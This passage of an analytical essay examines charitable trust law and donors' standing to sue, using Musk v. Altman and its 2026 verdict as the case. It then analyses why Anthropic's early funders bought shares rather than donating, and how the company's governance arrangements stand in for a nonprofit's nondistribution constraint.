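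The *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law that judges often follow, has changed too. The second edition, from 1959, expressly barred the settlor, the person who creates a trust, from suing. Section 94 of the third edition, from 2012, lists the settlor among those who may sue. The commentary's reasons are that society has an interest in honouring what donors reasonably expect and that charitable trusts need better enforcement.

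How far this helps donors in California is disputed. OpenAI argued that no California court had endorsed the 2012 change, and that a federal judge applying state law should not predict how that law will develop. OpenAI read *L.B. Research* as a case about a donor who had arranged for the money to leave UCLA if UCLA broke the terms, and two federal judges in Los Angeles had read it the same way. It also quoted a law review article by Iris Goodwin, who found that nearly all modern American authorities deny donors the right to sue unless the gift document reserves a right to get the property back. But that article dates from 2005, seven years before the new edition.

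### Gifts that create no trust

A donor who is allowed to enforce a charitable trust must still show that one exists. California courts look for an intention to create a trust, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. Under the *Restatement*, a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes does not.

A charity must still use a general gift for the purposes in its founding documents. OpenAI accepted this and cited a 1953 California case in which the court treated everything a charitable corporation owns as held in trust for its stated purposes. But that limit applies to every gift, so OpenAI argued that the limit gives no particular donor a right to sue.

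This is awkward for Hansmann's theory, in which the nonprofit's charter is a second, broader contract that protects people who can't specify what they are buying. If OpenAI is right about the law, donors who rely on the charter because they can't think of terms that would work have no right to enforce it. A donor who can specify what the money is for, like the one who paid for UCLA's professorship, has that right but needs the charter less. Most donors would then be protected only to the extent that an attorney general chose to enforce the charter.

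Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was for general support, so Open Philanthropy would have had a hard time identifying a trust if it had wanted to sue in 2025.

### The first rulings in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on February 29, 2024, and withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing. In August he sued again in federal court with 26 claims, and xAI, the AI company he controls, later joined him as a plaintiff. OpenAI called the lawsuit an attempt by "a frustrated commercial competitor" to slow it down. Musk could be right about the charity even if he wants to hurt a rival, but his case shows why courts hesitate to let donors sue, since the one donor with the money and the will to challenge OpenAI was also competing with it.

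In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, but offered a quick trial that autumn. According to Fortune (2025), she thought the case would depend on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, and strongly indicated that she would be inclined to stop the conversion if they had. The trial was not held until the following spring. By then OpenAI had completed its restructuring with the attorneys general's agreement, so a donor who won would have had to ask the judge to undo it.

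Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of the 26 claims early and postponed others, including the antitrust claims, to a possible second trial. In October 2025, she required Musk to choose between two overlapping claims. He dropped the claim that OpenAI had broken an implied contract with him and kept his claim for unjust enrichment, which asks a court to make someone give up a benefit that it would be unfair to keep.

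### The January 2026 order

OpenAI then asked for judgment without a trial. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor like Musk could sue, and left the disputed facts for the jury.

She decided that he could, both as a settlor and because he had a special interest in the trust. She reasoned that California's Supreme Court had adopted the second *Restatement* as state law in *Holt*, and that courts across the state had since relied on the third. She did not think courts had to adopt the third *Restatement* one phrase at a time.

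OpenAI next argued that Musk had cut his legal tie to the money by sending it through YC.org and donor-advised funds. It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a donor sued the sponsor of his donor-advised fund for charging excessive fees. The donor lost because he had kept no right to advise on the money that paid those fees. Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's position was different because he had a right to advise, had used it to send money to OpenAI, and was suing the charity that finally received the money, not the sponsor. She added that if intermediaries broke the tie, a large share of charitable trusts would become harder to enforce.

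This part of the order matters to other donors besides Musk, because rich donors commonly give through such funds. On OpenAI's argument, they would all have lost any right to enforce their gifts, usually without realising it. However, the ruling came from a single trial judge and does not bind other judges.

Musk said he had attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that these terms only repeated its own public commitments. Gonzalez Rogers thought such terms could still create a trust. A gift to a research hospital can create one if it is given to support medical research, even though the hospital already does that work. Musk could therefore in principle have required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit. Whether he had done so was a question of fact, which she left for trial.

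Her reading favored donors. If a term can match the charity's existing mission, it becomes hard to distinguish a gift for a specific purpose from one for general purposes, and many people who gave to OpenAI because of its stated mission might claim to have created a trust. They would still need evidence that they had made the mission a condition of the gift, rather than just approving of it.

Microsoft got two of the three claims against it dismissed, leaving the claim that it had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties to donors. The evidence included Kevin Scott's 2018 email about what the donors would think. It also included notes of an October 2020 meeting at which Microsoft's executives worried about getting "caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" an entity, presumably OpenAI. An investor who suspects that a charity is breaking its promises may therefore be sued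 too, which could give donors some indirect protection.

### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Four claims against OpenAI had been due to go to the jury, according to its April filing. OpenAI objected in the filing that Musk had just abandoned the only remedy he had been pursuing and wanted to substitute others (OpenAI, 2026). Musk dropped the two fraud claims, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Tech Brew, 2026).

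Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman from their jobs at the company, according to Michigan Public's *As trial against OpenAI begins, Elon Musk seeks Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). He also sought hundreds of billions of dollars from the defendants. He had earlier disclaimed any right to get his gifts back, so he was mostly asking for what an attorney general might seek on the public's behalf.

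His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a nonprofit museum. The museum may open a gift shop, he told the jury, but the shop "can't loot the museum and sell the Picassos". By this analogy, a charity may own a business, and whether the business does wrong depends on how much it takes. Molo put the turning point at Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023, The Next Web reported.

Because of that concession, Molo had to explain when the company had started to take the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI had moved its staff and nearly all its intellectual property into the company years before 2023, which sounds more like taking the nonprofit's assets than a later investment does. But a breach in 2019 would have been too old to sue over.

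Altman's 2023 dismissal came up again as evidence about his honesty. In his closing argument, Molo told jurors that the defendants "absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman", Bloomberg reported. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman, and that nothing supported Musk.

On May 18, after deliberating for two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, according to OPB, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own the same day and dismissed both claims as "untimely" (Fortune (2026)). The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not have to decide whom to believe about OpenAI's promises.

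OpenAI won the case, but no court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether he attached the terms he described, or whether OpenAI broke those terms.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. His lawyers were preparing the appeal by May 26, according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. Gonzalez Rogers had suggested that an appeal would be difficult, and appeals courts are generally reluctant to overturn findings of fact. An appeal could also hurt other donors. OpenAI could argue again that Musk had no right to sue, and if the Ninth Circuit agreed, donors would lose the part of the case that favored them.

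Musk's antitrust claims could still lead to a second trial, but they concern competition between AI companies and would not settle any questions about gifts. After the first trial, Gonzalez Rogers remarked that there was "a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026), which is discouraging for Musk.

### When the clock started

Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment. Each period began when he discovered the wrong or had reason to discover it. He filed in August 2024, so he needed to show that the first period began no earlier than August 2021 and the second no earlier than August 2022. The table shows the deadlines for several possible starting points.

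| If the clock started when ... | Charitable trust: sue by | Unjust enrichment: sue by |
|---|---|---|
| Musk suspected he "was being swindled" (September 2017) | September 2020 | September 2019 |
| Altman sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company (August 2018) | August 2021 | August 2020 |
| OpenAI announced the company (March 2019) | March 2022 | March 2021 |
| Musk wrote that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI (September 2020) | September 2023 | September 2022 |
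| Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion (January 2023) | January 2026 | January 2025 |

Musk testified that he realised what was happening in three phases, the third beginning around 2022. His lawsuit is timely only if the limitations period started with that third phase. The Ringer (2026) called the date convenient and thought the jurors had paid the argument little attention.

The argument deserves more sympathy than it got. A donor who sued in March 2019 would have had trouble showing that OpenAI had broken its promise, because the nonprofit controlled the company and investors' returns were capped. By January 2023, Microsoft had rights to as much as $92 billion in profits, and the donor's case was much stronger. But no single step between those dates was obviously the breach, and each one gave the donor another reason to be suspicious.

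Gradual change can make it harder for donors to sue, whether or not OpenAI planned it that way. If an organisation abandons its purpose in one step, donors can identify the breach and when it happened. When the change is gradual, a donor who sues early may have no breach to point to, and one who waits for a clear breach may be too late.

Musk complained that the ruling rewards people who keep their "looting quiet for a few years", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). His complaint is partly fair, because Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman told Musk how high the profit cap was, or that the nonprofit had given up nearly all its assets. But OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, and Altman had sent Musk the draft terms more than six months earlier.

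The assurances Musk got from Altman and Brockman in September 2017 helped him in January 2026, because Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could believe they had put his suspicions to rest. But seeking reassurance also weakened his position in one respect. OpenAI argued that the limitations period starts once a person learns facts that should make them suspicious enough to investigate, even if they don't yet know of a wrong. Under that test, a donor's email saying he fears being cheated is evidence that he should have started investigating.

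A donor in this position can ask for a tolling agreement, a signed promise that time spent in talks won't count towards the deadline for suing. Musk instead accepted an email expressing enthusiasm for the nonprofit structure and continued to pay OpenAI's rent.

OpenAI's other early donors probably face the same problem with the deadline for suing, since the 2019 announcement was public. They might argue that the 2025 restructuring was a new breach with its own deadline, but they would have to explain why a court should reject terms that two attorneys general accepted.

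### What an enforceable gift would have needed

The rulings and the arguments on both sides suggest four terms that would have strengthened a donor's position, though each would also have had a drawback for OpenAI.

| Term | What it might have required of OpenAI | Cost to the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Written restriction | Use the gift only for research it publishes, and keep the results in the nonprofit | It can't easily change course, even if publishing turns out to be dangerous |
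| Reversion, or transfer to another charity | Hand over an equal sum if it breaks the restriction | It carries a possible debt that worries lenders and investors |
| Reporting | Tell the donor each year how it used the money, and give notice before moving staff or intellectual property | It spends staff time and reveals its plans to someone who may become a rival |
| Named enforcer | Accept that a particular person or charity may sue, even after the donor has left or died | It risks lawsuits, including hostile ones |

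A donor's restriction has to be narrower than the charity's purposes, or at least clearly a condition of the gift. After a breach, sending the money to a second charity is usually better than returning it to the donor, because donors generally can't deduct a gift they have a real chance of getting back. Reporting would have given Musk a clear date for any breach, though it would also have started the time limit for suing.

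Donor-advised funds make it harder for donors to enforce OpenAI's promise. According to OpenAI, the funds' sponsors don't let donors attach material restrictions to grants. A donor who wanted enforceable terms would probably have had to give directly to OpenAI after it received its tax exemption.

Even well-drafted gift terms might not have stopped OpenAI from creating the capped-profit company. If OpenAI had owed another charity all $38 million of Musk's money in 2019, it could have paid with less than 4 percent of Microsoft's first investment. A term that kept research results inside the nonprofit would have been a much greater obstacle but hard to apply, because the lab mixed many donors' money and nobody could say which gift had paid for which discovery.

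A written restriction might still have given a donor a say before Microsoft's money arrived. In its 2019, 2021 and 2023 agreements with Microsoft, OpenAI stated that the deals would not breach its obligations to anyone else. If a restriction like the one in the table had been in force, OpenAI could not safely have made that statement without first asking the donor for a release. The donor could then have refused, or agreed in return for a better safeguard. Musk was supplying most of OpenAI's cash in 2016 and could probably have insisted on such a term, but a donor of a few thousand dollars could not have.

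## Why Anthropic's early funders bought shares

Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so its early funders had no nondistribution constraint to rely on, even though they were hardly better able than OpenAI's donors to check its work. Either something else reassured them, or they wanted something a nonprofit couldn't give them.

### The rounds of 2021 and 2022

Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million when the company was a few months old. In April 2022, it announced another $580 million.

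| | May 2021 | April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $124 million | $580 million |
| Lead investor | Jaan Tallinn | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Other named investors | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt | Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, James McClave, Jaan Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| Planned use | Research on large AI systems that people can steer, interpret and rely on | Large-scale infrastructure for experiments on the safety of such systems |

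FTX invested $500 million, according to Fortune, or 86 percent of the second round. Ellison and Singh were senior colleagues of Bankman-Fried, so nearly all of the round may have come from one group of people. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The Center for Emerging Risk Research is a nonprofit funder, so it may not distribute its own profits, but it was buying shares in a company that could.

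Anthropic did not describe the shares' voting rights in either announcement. Tallinn later wrote that FTX's shares had no votes. He could apparently have joined the board, but preferred to have someone else there.

The announcements also contain little about motives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was pleased to have investors who "support us in this mission" and expected to concentrate on research for now. None of the investors gave a reason for investing. Only Tallinn has since explained his reasons at any length, so most of the direct evidence concerns one investor and dates from after the investment.

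### The precedent of DeepMind

Tallinn had already tried to influence an AI lab as a shareholder. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, which was founded in 2010. Musk was also an early investor, and said in 2014 that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them, not for the return. Both men were buying access, much as Open Philanthropy did with its grant to OpenAI.

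When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it paid the investors for their shares, which ended any say the shares had given them. Unlike DeepMind's investors, OpenAI's donors had some protection against a takeover, because a nonprofit has no shares to buy. By investing in Anthropic, Tallinn returned to owning shares, even though his shares in DeepMind had not protected his say when the company was sold.

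Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that his philosophy had been to "displace money that doesn't care". He had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. Displacement makes sense only if a lab would get its money anyway and if it matters who provides it. Tallinn believed Anthropic would have got its money anyway. He has written that the founders could have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, and he guessed that they didn't want investors' appetite for profit to shape their early strategy.

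If that guess is right, Anthropic's founders chose investors partly for their lack of interest in profit. Investors who don't press for dividends leave managers freer to spend on safety, which is a little of what the nondistribution constraint does. This effect lasts only while those investors have the most influence. By November 2026 Anthropic had more than 400 venture investors, according to PitchBook figures in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

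### Whether a share of the profits replaces the constraint

Hansmann thought donors had most reason to fear that the people running an organization would take its profits for themselves. Shares protect their owners from this, because founders who pay themselves a dividend must pay the same amount on every other share of the same class. Founders can still draw excessive salaries, but so can the managers of a nonprofit.

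A share does much less for a funder who cares about safety. Suppose a lab saves $100 million by dropping a safety programme and passes the whole saving to shareholders. A funder who owns 5 percent gets $5 million, which could pay for safety research elsewhere. To make up for the lost programme, each of those dollars would have to do 20 times as much good as a dollar spent on the programme. In general, if the funder owns a fraction f of the company, money spent elsewhere has to be 1/f times as effective.

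Even so, $5 million is better than the nothing a donor would have received. The nondistribution constraint would not have saved the safety programme either, because a nonprofit can drop such a programme without distributing profits to anyone. A funder who mainly feared unsafe research therefore gave up rather little by buying shares.

Buying shares is harder to explain for a funder who feared that a few people would capture the gains from AI, because the early shareholders would be among those few. OpenAI's investors had accepted a cap on their returns in 2019, but there is no sign that anyone asked Anthropic for one. The explanation is sound within its limits, but it rests on theory, since none of Anthropic's funders is on record as saying that a share of the profits made the constraint unnecessary.

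### Giving the gains away later

In an online exchange with people who thought that anyone worried about AI shouldn't invest in it, Tallinn said that he invests in AI and spends the proceeds on AI safety. He conceded that their criticism was fair, but argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money without him and that he gives away more when he is richer.

He also argued that safety work needs his money most if AI progresses fast. Shares in an AI lab should be worth the most in that case, so owning them is a hedge. A donor to OpenAI in 2017 had no such hedge, because the money was already spent and any gains from fast progress would go to others.

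Tallinn accepts that the plan has a weakness, which is that shares in a private company are hard to sell. If dangerous AI arrives within a few years, there may be no time to sell them and spend the money well. Anthropic did not list its shares until five and a half years after he invested. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of his main channels for giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. But he has said that both the price of cryptocurrency and the difficulty of selling shares limit his giving, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from his Anthropic shares.

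This is the best direct evidence for any of the explanations, but it is one investor's account, given years later to people who were criticising him, and it differs from the reason he had given Semafor. The two reasons are compatible, since an investor can hope to improve a company and also plan to give away whatever it earns him.

The plan shifts the contract-failure problem from the lab to the funder. If the funder will use the lab's surplus for the public good, nobody needs to trust the lab to do so, but somebody has to trust the funder. Tallinn only has to trust himself, which may be why giving later appeals to rich people who are confident of their own intentions. Everyone else has only a promise from a private person who could legally keep the money.

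### Knowing the founders

Tallinn met Dario Amodei through MIRI, the safety research nonprofit, and saw him regularly while Amodei was at OpenAI. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he contacted him immediately. Semafor also reports that Tallinn had offered to support OpenAI's safety research but put no money into OpenAI. OpenAI had thanked him as a new donor in 2018, but its donor lists were not reliable, so perhaps the gift never arrived. If so, he was more willing to back Amodei's company than the nonprofit where Amodei had worked.

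Moskovitz also had a close connection to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, who advised him on giving and was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Karnofsky reportedly recommended the investment. Tallinn's and Moskovitz's investments fit well with Glaeser and Shleifer's idea that a founder's known character could take the place of the nonprofit form. Less is known about why Bankman-Fried invested.

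Tallinn, at least, did not trust the founders completely. He told Semafor that he had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start, because he welcomed a lab that cared about safety but worried that another competitor might speed up the race. Around that time he discussed the investment with MIRI's leaders, and he hesitated because he might seem to be endorsing a new lab. He then argued that Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, should join Anthropic's board as "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser joined and stayed until 2024. Open Philanthropy had obtained the same safeguard at OpenAI, a trusted person on the board, and Tallinn wanted it even though he knew Anthropic's founders.

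Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, moved in the same circles as Anthropic's early funders but turned down an invitation to invest in the first round. He doubted that Anthropic's key people would be careful enough, and he did not want to signal that starting another lab was a good idea. He thought the company had invited people like him partly to gain their implicit endorsement. Benjamin Hoffman had suspected something similar of OpenAI in 2017. Tallinn acknowledges that investors known for caring about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit, but he isn't sure they did.

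### The price of large models

OpenAI received about $133 million in donations in its first five years. Anthropic raised almost as much in its first round, and more than four times as much in its second. Anthropic planned from the start to build large models, which need a lot of computing power, and its founders had watched OpenAI run short of donations and turn to Microsoft.

The sums are strong evidence that a nonprofit would have struggled by 2022, but weaker evidence for 2021. Gifts might have covered the $124 million raised in 2021, especially if Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt had been willing to donate what they invested. But a founder who expected to need billions later would have had little reason to start with a nonprofit, which couldn't sell shares, and Anthropic's founders had just seen how awkward it was to add a company to a charity afterwards.

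None of this shows that the funders reasoned the same way. Tallinn's remark that Anthropic could have raised its money from venture capitalists implies that he saw it as a business with ordinary prospects, and he seems never to have said that he would have preferred to make a gift. The founders chose the company's form, and the funders could only accept it or decline to invest. On the public evidence, the cost of large models explains much better why Anthropic offered shares than why these funders bought them.

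### What stood in for the constraint

Anthropic has adopted several arrangements that might reassure someone who would otherwise want a nonprofit, but only two of them existed when the early funders invested.

| Arrangement | Before the early rounds? | What it affects | Who could weaken or abandon it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit charter | Yes | What directors must consider | Directors, through the weight they give to profit |
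| Founders' pledges | Yes, by Anthropic's account | What founders do with their own shares | Each founder |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not in public | Who sits on the board | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Public Benefit Fund | No, it dates from October 2026 | What happens to 5 percent of the shares | Anthropic's board |

Anthropic's charter requires its directors to balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls this a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and suggests that some investors might pay less for the stock because of it. That comparison is hard to accept, because OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation and the foundation has the power to replace its directors.

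Anthropic says its co-founders pledged at the founding to donate 80 percent of their shares. A founder who is certain to keep the pledge can enjoy at most a fifth of any saving, so d in Glaeser and Shleifer's model is 0.2 or less, compared with 0.25 for the nonprofit manager in the worked example. On this reading, the pledge is as good as or slightly better than the nondistribution constraint.

But a founder can abandon the pledge. Anthropic acknowledged in its stock market filing that the pledges are voluntary and not legally binding, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The seven co-founders' holdings were together worth about $142 billion the day after trading began. If they honor their pledges, they will give away about $114 billion and keep about $4 billion each. The temptation to keep more has grown greatly since 2021, and the pledge depends on the founders' consciences, which it is supposed to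 support. An early funder who knew the founders well might have thought this good enough, but a stranger would have had less reason to.

The trust deals with control, not money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, from the final prospectus, that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors through rights it has held since February 2026. Its trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. One of the five trustee positions was vacant at the time of the filing.

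Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of that vote and no claim on profits, so the founders can fill those three seats by themselves. Many of the shareholders with the largest claims on profits can't vote on general matters, including Amazon, which owns 14.6 percent of the stock, and Google, which owns 13.4 percent.

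The nondistribution constraint bars a nonprofit from distributing profits to the people who control it. Anthropic has mostly separated profit from control by withholding control from investors, beginning with FTX. The trustees, who do have control, hold no financial stake in the company. The founders have both control and a stake, which is the combination the constraint exists to prevent.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave. He also thought the trust looked designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Employees would have a financial stake in any dispute with the trust, since their options and other stock awards were worth close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the offering price,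 according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. They may also have a formal vote, which OpenAI's staff lacked when they overturned the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023.

About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged some of their shares to charity, and the company matches these pledges. Matching cost it $541 million in 2025, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The pledges reduce the conflict for some employees, though someone who plans to give shares away may still want them to be worth a lot.

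The newest arrangement is a charitable fund. In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to the fund, worth about $70 billion at the offering price (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add up to 2 percent more each time the share price rises by half and stays there. Anthropic counts roughly 20 percent of its shares as dedicated to the public good, including the fund, the pledges and the matching programme.

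That is close to the OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 22.5 percent, but the two figures measure different things. An attorney general can hold OpenAI's foundation to its charitable purposes, whereas Anthropic's fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose a company over a charity because a company can give in more ways. The board decides where the money goes until it approves a structure for running the fund. The fund may well do a great deal of good, but it gives outsiders less legal assurance than the donors Hansmann described would have had from a small relief agency.

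### Whether Anthropic is a nonprofit enterprise

Hwang and Lund define nonprofit enterprise as a nonprofit, or a related charitable body such as a trust, that gets its income mainly from business. They include companies controlled by such a body, because the body's board chooses its own successors and answers to no shareholders. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and since February 2026 they have elected most of the company's directors. The term now roughly fits Anthropic in terms of who appoints the board, subject to Mowshowitz's point about who can overrule the trust.

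Anthropic's early funders could not have relied on the Long-Term Benefit Trust when they bought shares in 2021 and 2022, because it did not yet elect a majority of the board.

The label also doesn't show who receives the profits. The Carlsberg Foundation, one of Hwang and Lund's main examples, controls the brewer and spends its dividends on scientific research. Anthropic's trust has no claim on the company's profits, which belong to the shareholders. Hansmann defined a nonprofit as an organisation barred from distributing its profits, and Anthropic has never been subject to that restriction.

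Anthropic set up the trust as a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim instead of named people. It is not clearly the charitable trust that Hwang and Lund describe, so it is doubtful that an attorney general could police it as California's and Delaware's policed OpenAI's nonprofit. The trust agreement lets Anthropic enforce the trust, and also groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Anthropic's investors may therefore have a clearer right to go to court over its mission than OpenAI's donors ever had. Shareholders who stand to gain from a rising share price are an odd choice to enforce a promise to put something else first, but a few of the early ones might want to do it.

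### What became of the early stakes

FTX collapsed seven months after Anthropic announced the second round. Its bankruptcy managers sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for $884 million, 77 percent more than FTX had paid, and used the money to repay customers. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8 percent of the company and says institutional buyers bought it. If FTX had kept the shares, they would have been worth more than $20 billion in November 2026, even if later investment had diluted the stake to about 2 percent.

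Bankman-Fried had promised to give away most of his fortune, so his investment in Anthropic was a very large test of the idea that funders can invest first and donate later. The gain rightly went to people whose money his companies had taken, and none of it went to AI safety. A promise to donate later depends on the person who makes it staying solvent and honest, and Anthropic's other backers could check this about Bankman-Fried no better than his customers could.

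A gift would not have been entirely safe either. After FTX collapsed, recipients of grants from its charitable fund had to give money back, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports. Anthropic fared better than many of those recipients because the bankruptcy managers could sell FTX's shares in the company without taking cash from it. Since the shares carried no votes, neither Bankman-Fried nor the buyers gained any control over Anthropic.

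Moskovitz has moved Anthropic shares into a philanthropic vehicle, which makes his intention to give closer to a legal duty. The nondistribution constraint therefore applies to his gains, though it never applied to the lab. This is probably the closest any early Anthropic investor has come to the assurance Hansmann described.

A shareholder can give away shares and still vote them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that 4.6 million of the shares listed under Dario Amodei's name belong to donor-advised funds. He votes them under an agreement with the funds, but can't take back the donation, which was worth about $380 million at the offering price.

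The 2026 filings contain much less information about the early funders than about the founders. Each co-founder had about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4 percent of the company, before selling a small part in the offering. American companies have to list only directors, senior executives and holders of more than 5 percent of a class of voting stock. A funder who bought early and was diluted by later rounds can therefore own very valuable shares without being listed. Press accounts of the filings give no figures for Tallinn or Moskovitz.

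Tallinn still held his shares in April 2023, but by then he thought his plan to steer AI companies by investing in them had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic far more careful about safety than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such work.

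### Whether shareholders can judge the company freely

Another reason Dai declined to invest was to avoid becoming biased in Anthropic's favour in what he thought and said. This worry is stronger for a grantmaker, because the people it funds may adjust their opinions to suit it. Researchers who favour halting AI development might keep quiet if they think their next grant depends on somebody with shares in a lab.

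Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated in 2026 that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is likely to be one of the two main channels for this money, alongside the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient has directed about $7 billion since it began.

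TNW concludes that independent scrutiny of AI labs will come to depend on what the labs are worth. Grantmakers may judge a lab too kindly, and even if they don't, the money for scrutiny will shrink whenever the labs' shares fall. The second problem is plausible because Anthropic's shares have already fallen, from an opening price of $111.50 on their first day, according to Cameron, to a close of $88.91 on their second, according to Zinner.

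Some critics believe that money has already biased judgments. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* mentions Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic alongside $97 million in grants from Open Philanthropy to a Georgetown University research centre, two of whose staff joined the Biden administration. But Open Philanthropy made the grants between 2019 and 2021, and Anthropic did not exist for most of that period. The grants might show that a rich donor had influence in Washington, but they are poor evidence that he used it to benefit his investment.

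Tallinn's behaviour is the best evidence against the general worry. He led Anthropic's first round, and two years later he told a journalist that the company was "dealing with dangerous stuff" and that governments should cap the computing power for training new models. A cap would presumably have hurt his investment. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter that Anthropic wouldn't sign.

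But Tallinn was free to speak because the money was his and nobody could cut him off. A researcher who lives on grants is in a weaker position, and Tallinn's frankness doesn't show that other investors were equally frank. Outsiders also can't know what a funder would have said without the shares. Still, at least one harsh critic of Anthropic has evidently not been silenced within the movement that its early backers came from. In *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*, a post on the movement's main forum, the Effective Altruism Forum, Mikhail Samin accuses the company's leaders of misleading people, lobbying to weaken regulation and breaking the promise on which they founded it.

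Moving shares into a charity, as Moskovitz did, removes the donor's personal gain, but a charity whose budget consists of Anthropic shares still has an interest in their price, because a higher price lets it do more of what it considers good. Selling the shares and holding something else is a more complete remedy, and has been much easier since November 2026. The drawback, for anyone who shares Tallinn's reasoning, is that a funder who sells also gives up the hedge against rapid progress.

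### LawZero and xAI

Some of the same funders went back to giving when a project was suited to donations. In June 2025 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It started with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. Tallinn and Schmidt had both bought shares in Anthropic's first round, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

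These funders can't have thought that the nonprofit form guaranteed anything, since OpenAI was then in a public fight over its restructuring. But LawZero had no product to sell and did not need billions of dollars, so it had less reason than OpenAI to restructure. Bengio wanted a nonprofit to shield the work from commercial and political pressure. There was also no prospect of a surplus for donors to share. The funders seem to have accepted whichever form, charity or company, suited the people and work they wanted to support.

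In 2023 Musk founded xAI as a for-profit benefit corporation, Nevada's legal form for a company with a stated public purpose. xAI had given up that status by May 2024, while his first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission was still before a California court. It has since become part of SpaceX, which he also runs. Musk had demanded that OpenAI stay a nonprofit after its other founders refused him control. He controlled xAI from the beginning and did not place it under a nondistribution constraint.
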